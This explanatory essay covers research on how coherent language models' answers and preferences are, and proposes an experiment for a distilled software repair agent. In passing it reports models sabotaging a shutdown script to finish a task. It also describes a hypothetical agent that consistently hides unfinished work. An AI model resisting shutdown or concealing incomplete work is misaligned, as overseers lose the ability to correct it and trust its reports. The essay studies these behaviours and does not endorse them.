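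The variance of the student's answers falls from 0.48 to 0.43 on each question. Across the two questions together, total error stays at 2.00 and error-incoherence falls from 0.48 to 0.43. Researchers studying the effects of a distilled scaffold should therefore report bias and variance separately, because error-incoherence alone may not show whether the model improved.

Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities that o4-mini gave to each option across as many as 32 runs. Unlike voting, this leaves bias unchanged, because an average of *E* runs has the same expected value as a single run. Variance falls to 1/*E* of its original size. With five runs, variance in the example falls from 0.48 to about 0.10. Error falls to 0.82 on the question the model usually gets wrong and to 0.42 on the other, and error-incoherence falls to 0.12 and 0.23, respectively.

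Averaging helps even on the first question because squared error penalizes a hedged answer less than a confident wrong one. But a student that has learned the averaged probabilities may still have to give a single answer. If it draws that answer at random according to those probabilities, it will be wrong on the first question 60% of the time, as often as the original model. Many of a repair agent's decisions also require a single choice, such as whether to delete a failing test or leave it alone.

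### Disagreement about what the variation means

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) object in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that a coherent model can give varying answers when a question is ambiguous. In one set of experiments, for example, models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task, but this resistance largely disappeared when other researchers made clear that accepting shutdown took priority over the task. A coherent model's answers may also vary because it is indifferent between the options. When researchers let GPT-4o give a neutral answer to questions about which of two nations' citizens to save, it did so every time.

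Graham and colleagues also reanalyzed Hägele and colleagues' data and reported that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size. They found cases in which error-incoherence gives counterintuitive results, as it does in the voting example.

A similar dispute concerns what models prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ*, and fitted these numbers to the choices with the formula

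*P*(*x* chosen over *y*) = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²))

where Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability using the normal curve. The fit improved with model size. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Random preferences would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge as models grow.

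*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) replies that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices proves little, because coherent values should carry over to altered choices. A model that would rather save ten people than build a park should also choose saving a hundred over the park. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements. On average over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the resulting preference series never dipped as the statement became more attractive, though the test was strict, since one small dip was enough to fail. When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time, so they evidently understood which was better.

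Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, including the smallest, Nano, which rose from 25.3% to 58.2%, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. Size did not predict coherence. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, which led Ajayi and colleagues to conjecture that distillation itself makes student models more coherent. That would directly support the coherence argument, but the evidence is weak because Nano, which is smaller still, had the lowest score of the three without reasoning, and the comparison doesn't isolate distillation from other differences in training.

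How coherent a model appears depends heavily on the test. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on the efficiency index, higher than people in similar experiments. Those tests used two goods and few budgets, and few people would conclude that GPT-3.5 had steadier aims than an adult. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay for one, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models are better at staying coherent about economic content than at staying stable when irrelevant features of a question change.

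### Narrow training can make a model contradict itself

Graham and colleagues devised their own test to avoid questions that are ambiguous or unimportant. It has 175 questions, such as whether someone who has had four beers may drive home. Each model answers every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorts the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If a share *p*ₖ of the answers takes position *k*, the spread of answers is

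*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

A 15–5 split between two positions gives 0.56 nats, equivalent to about 1.75 equally common positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06 nats. Graham and colleagues caution that a low score doesn't mean a model is coherent, because the test detects only glaring contradictions. Their choice of questions may also favor models whose developers trained them on similar questions.

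They then tested versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow data. Training on insecure code raised the average spread to 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 positions. This model gave five incompatible descriptions of itself across 20 answers when asked who it was. Another model, trained on harmless-looking details that match Hitler's biography, was as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. Models trained on economics answers with a political slant also became less consistent, but did no worse on a mathematics test.

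A checklist for software repair is much safer to train on than insecure code. But the repair agent's training runs would also be narrow, so the company can't assume that training on them keeps the agent's other behavior as consistent as before. Mixing ordinary data into the economics training restored consistency to its original level, though Graham and colleagues call this result inconclusive because they ran only a few trials. Making the training answers sound more like an assistant's had no clear effect.

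### The missing experiment

Researchers don't seem to have directly tested whether distilling a scaffold makes a model more coherent. In related work, Aguiar and Kashaev trained a forecasting model on artificial choices that satisfied GARP, and its errors in predicting real people's choices fell by 17% to 31%. They didn't report whether the model's predictions had become more consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that no study has yet run revealed-preference tests on models trained with certain newer methods for learning from human preferences.

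To run the experiment, the company with the repair agent could first give the original model a set of consistency tests unrelated to software, once with the checklist in its prompt and once without. If the checklist doesn't make the model more consistent in other work even when it is in the prompt, training has no such benefit to preserve.

The company would then train one copy on repair jobs, using context distillation from a teacher with the checklist in its prompt. A control copy would get the same jobs and amount of training, but its teacher would have an irrelevant text of similar length in its prompt. Both copies would take the consistency tests without any checklist. Since results can vary between training runs, the company would need several copies of each kind.

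Suppose the average spread on Graham and colleagues' questions is 0.06 nats before training, 0.10 for the copies that learned from the checklist and 0.16 for the controls. If we compared only the first two numbers, the checklist would seem to have made the model less coherent. But comparing the checklist copies with the controls would show that the checklist had prevented more than half of the damage from narrow training. A third set of copies, trained with ordinary data mixed in, could show whether the damage was avoidable.

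The tests should cover conduct as well as opinions. The agents could review contracts and plan trips, including some jobs that are impossible to finish, and the company would record how often each agent admits that it didn't finish. Andrews suggests adding budget problems, which don't need correct answers because the test only checks whether an agent's choices are consistent with each other. He recommends keeping the model in one role for each batch of problems, since a grocery shopper and a pension adviser may reasonably choose differently. The company could also reword the questions and change the order of the options, to distinguish lasting preferences from reactions to the wording or order.

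It would also have to look at what the agents had come to do consistently. As Andrews stresses, a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice while pursuing a terrible objective. For example, an agent that always hid its unfinished work, whether on a contract, a trip or a repair, would score very well on consistency.
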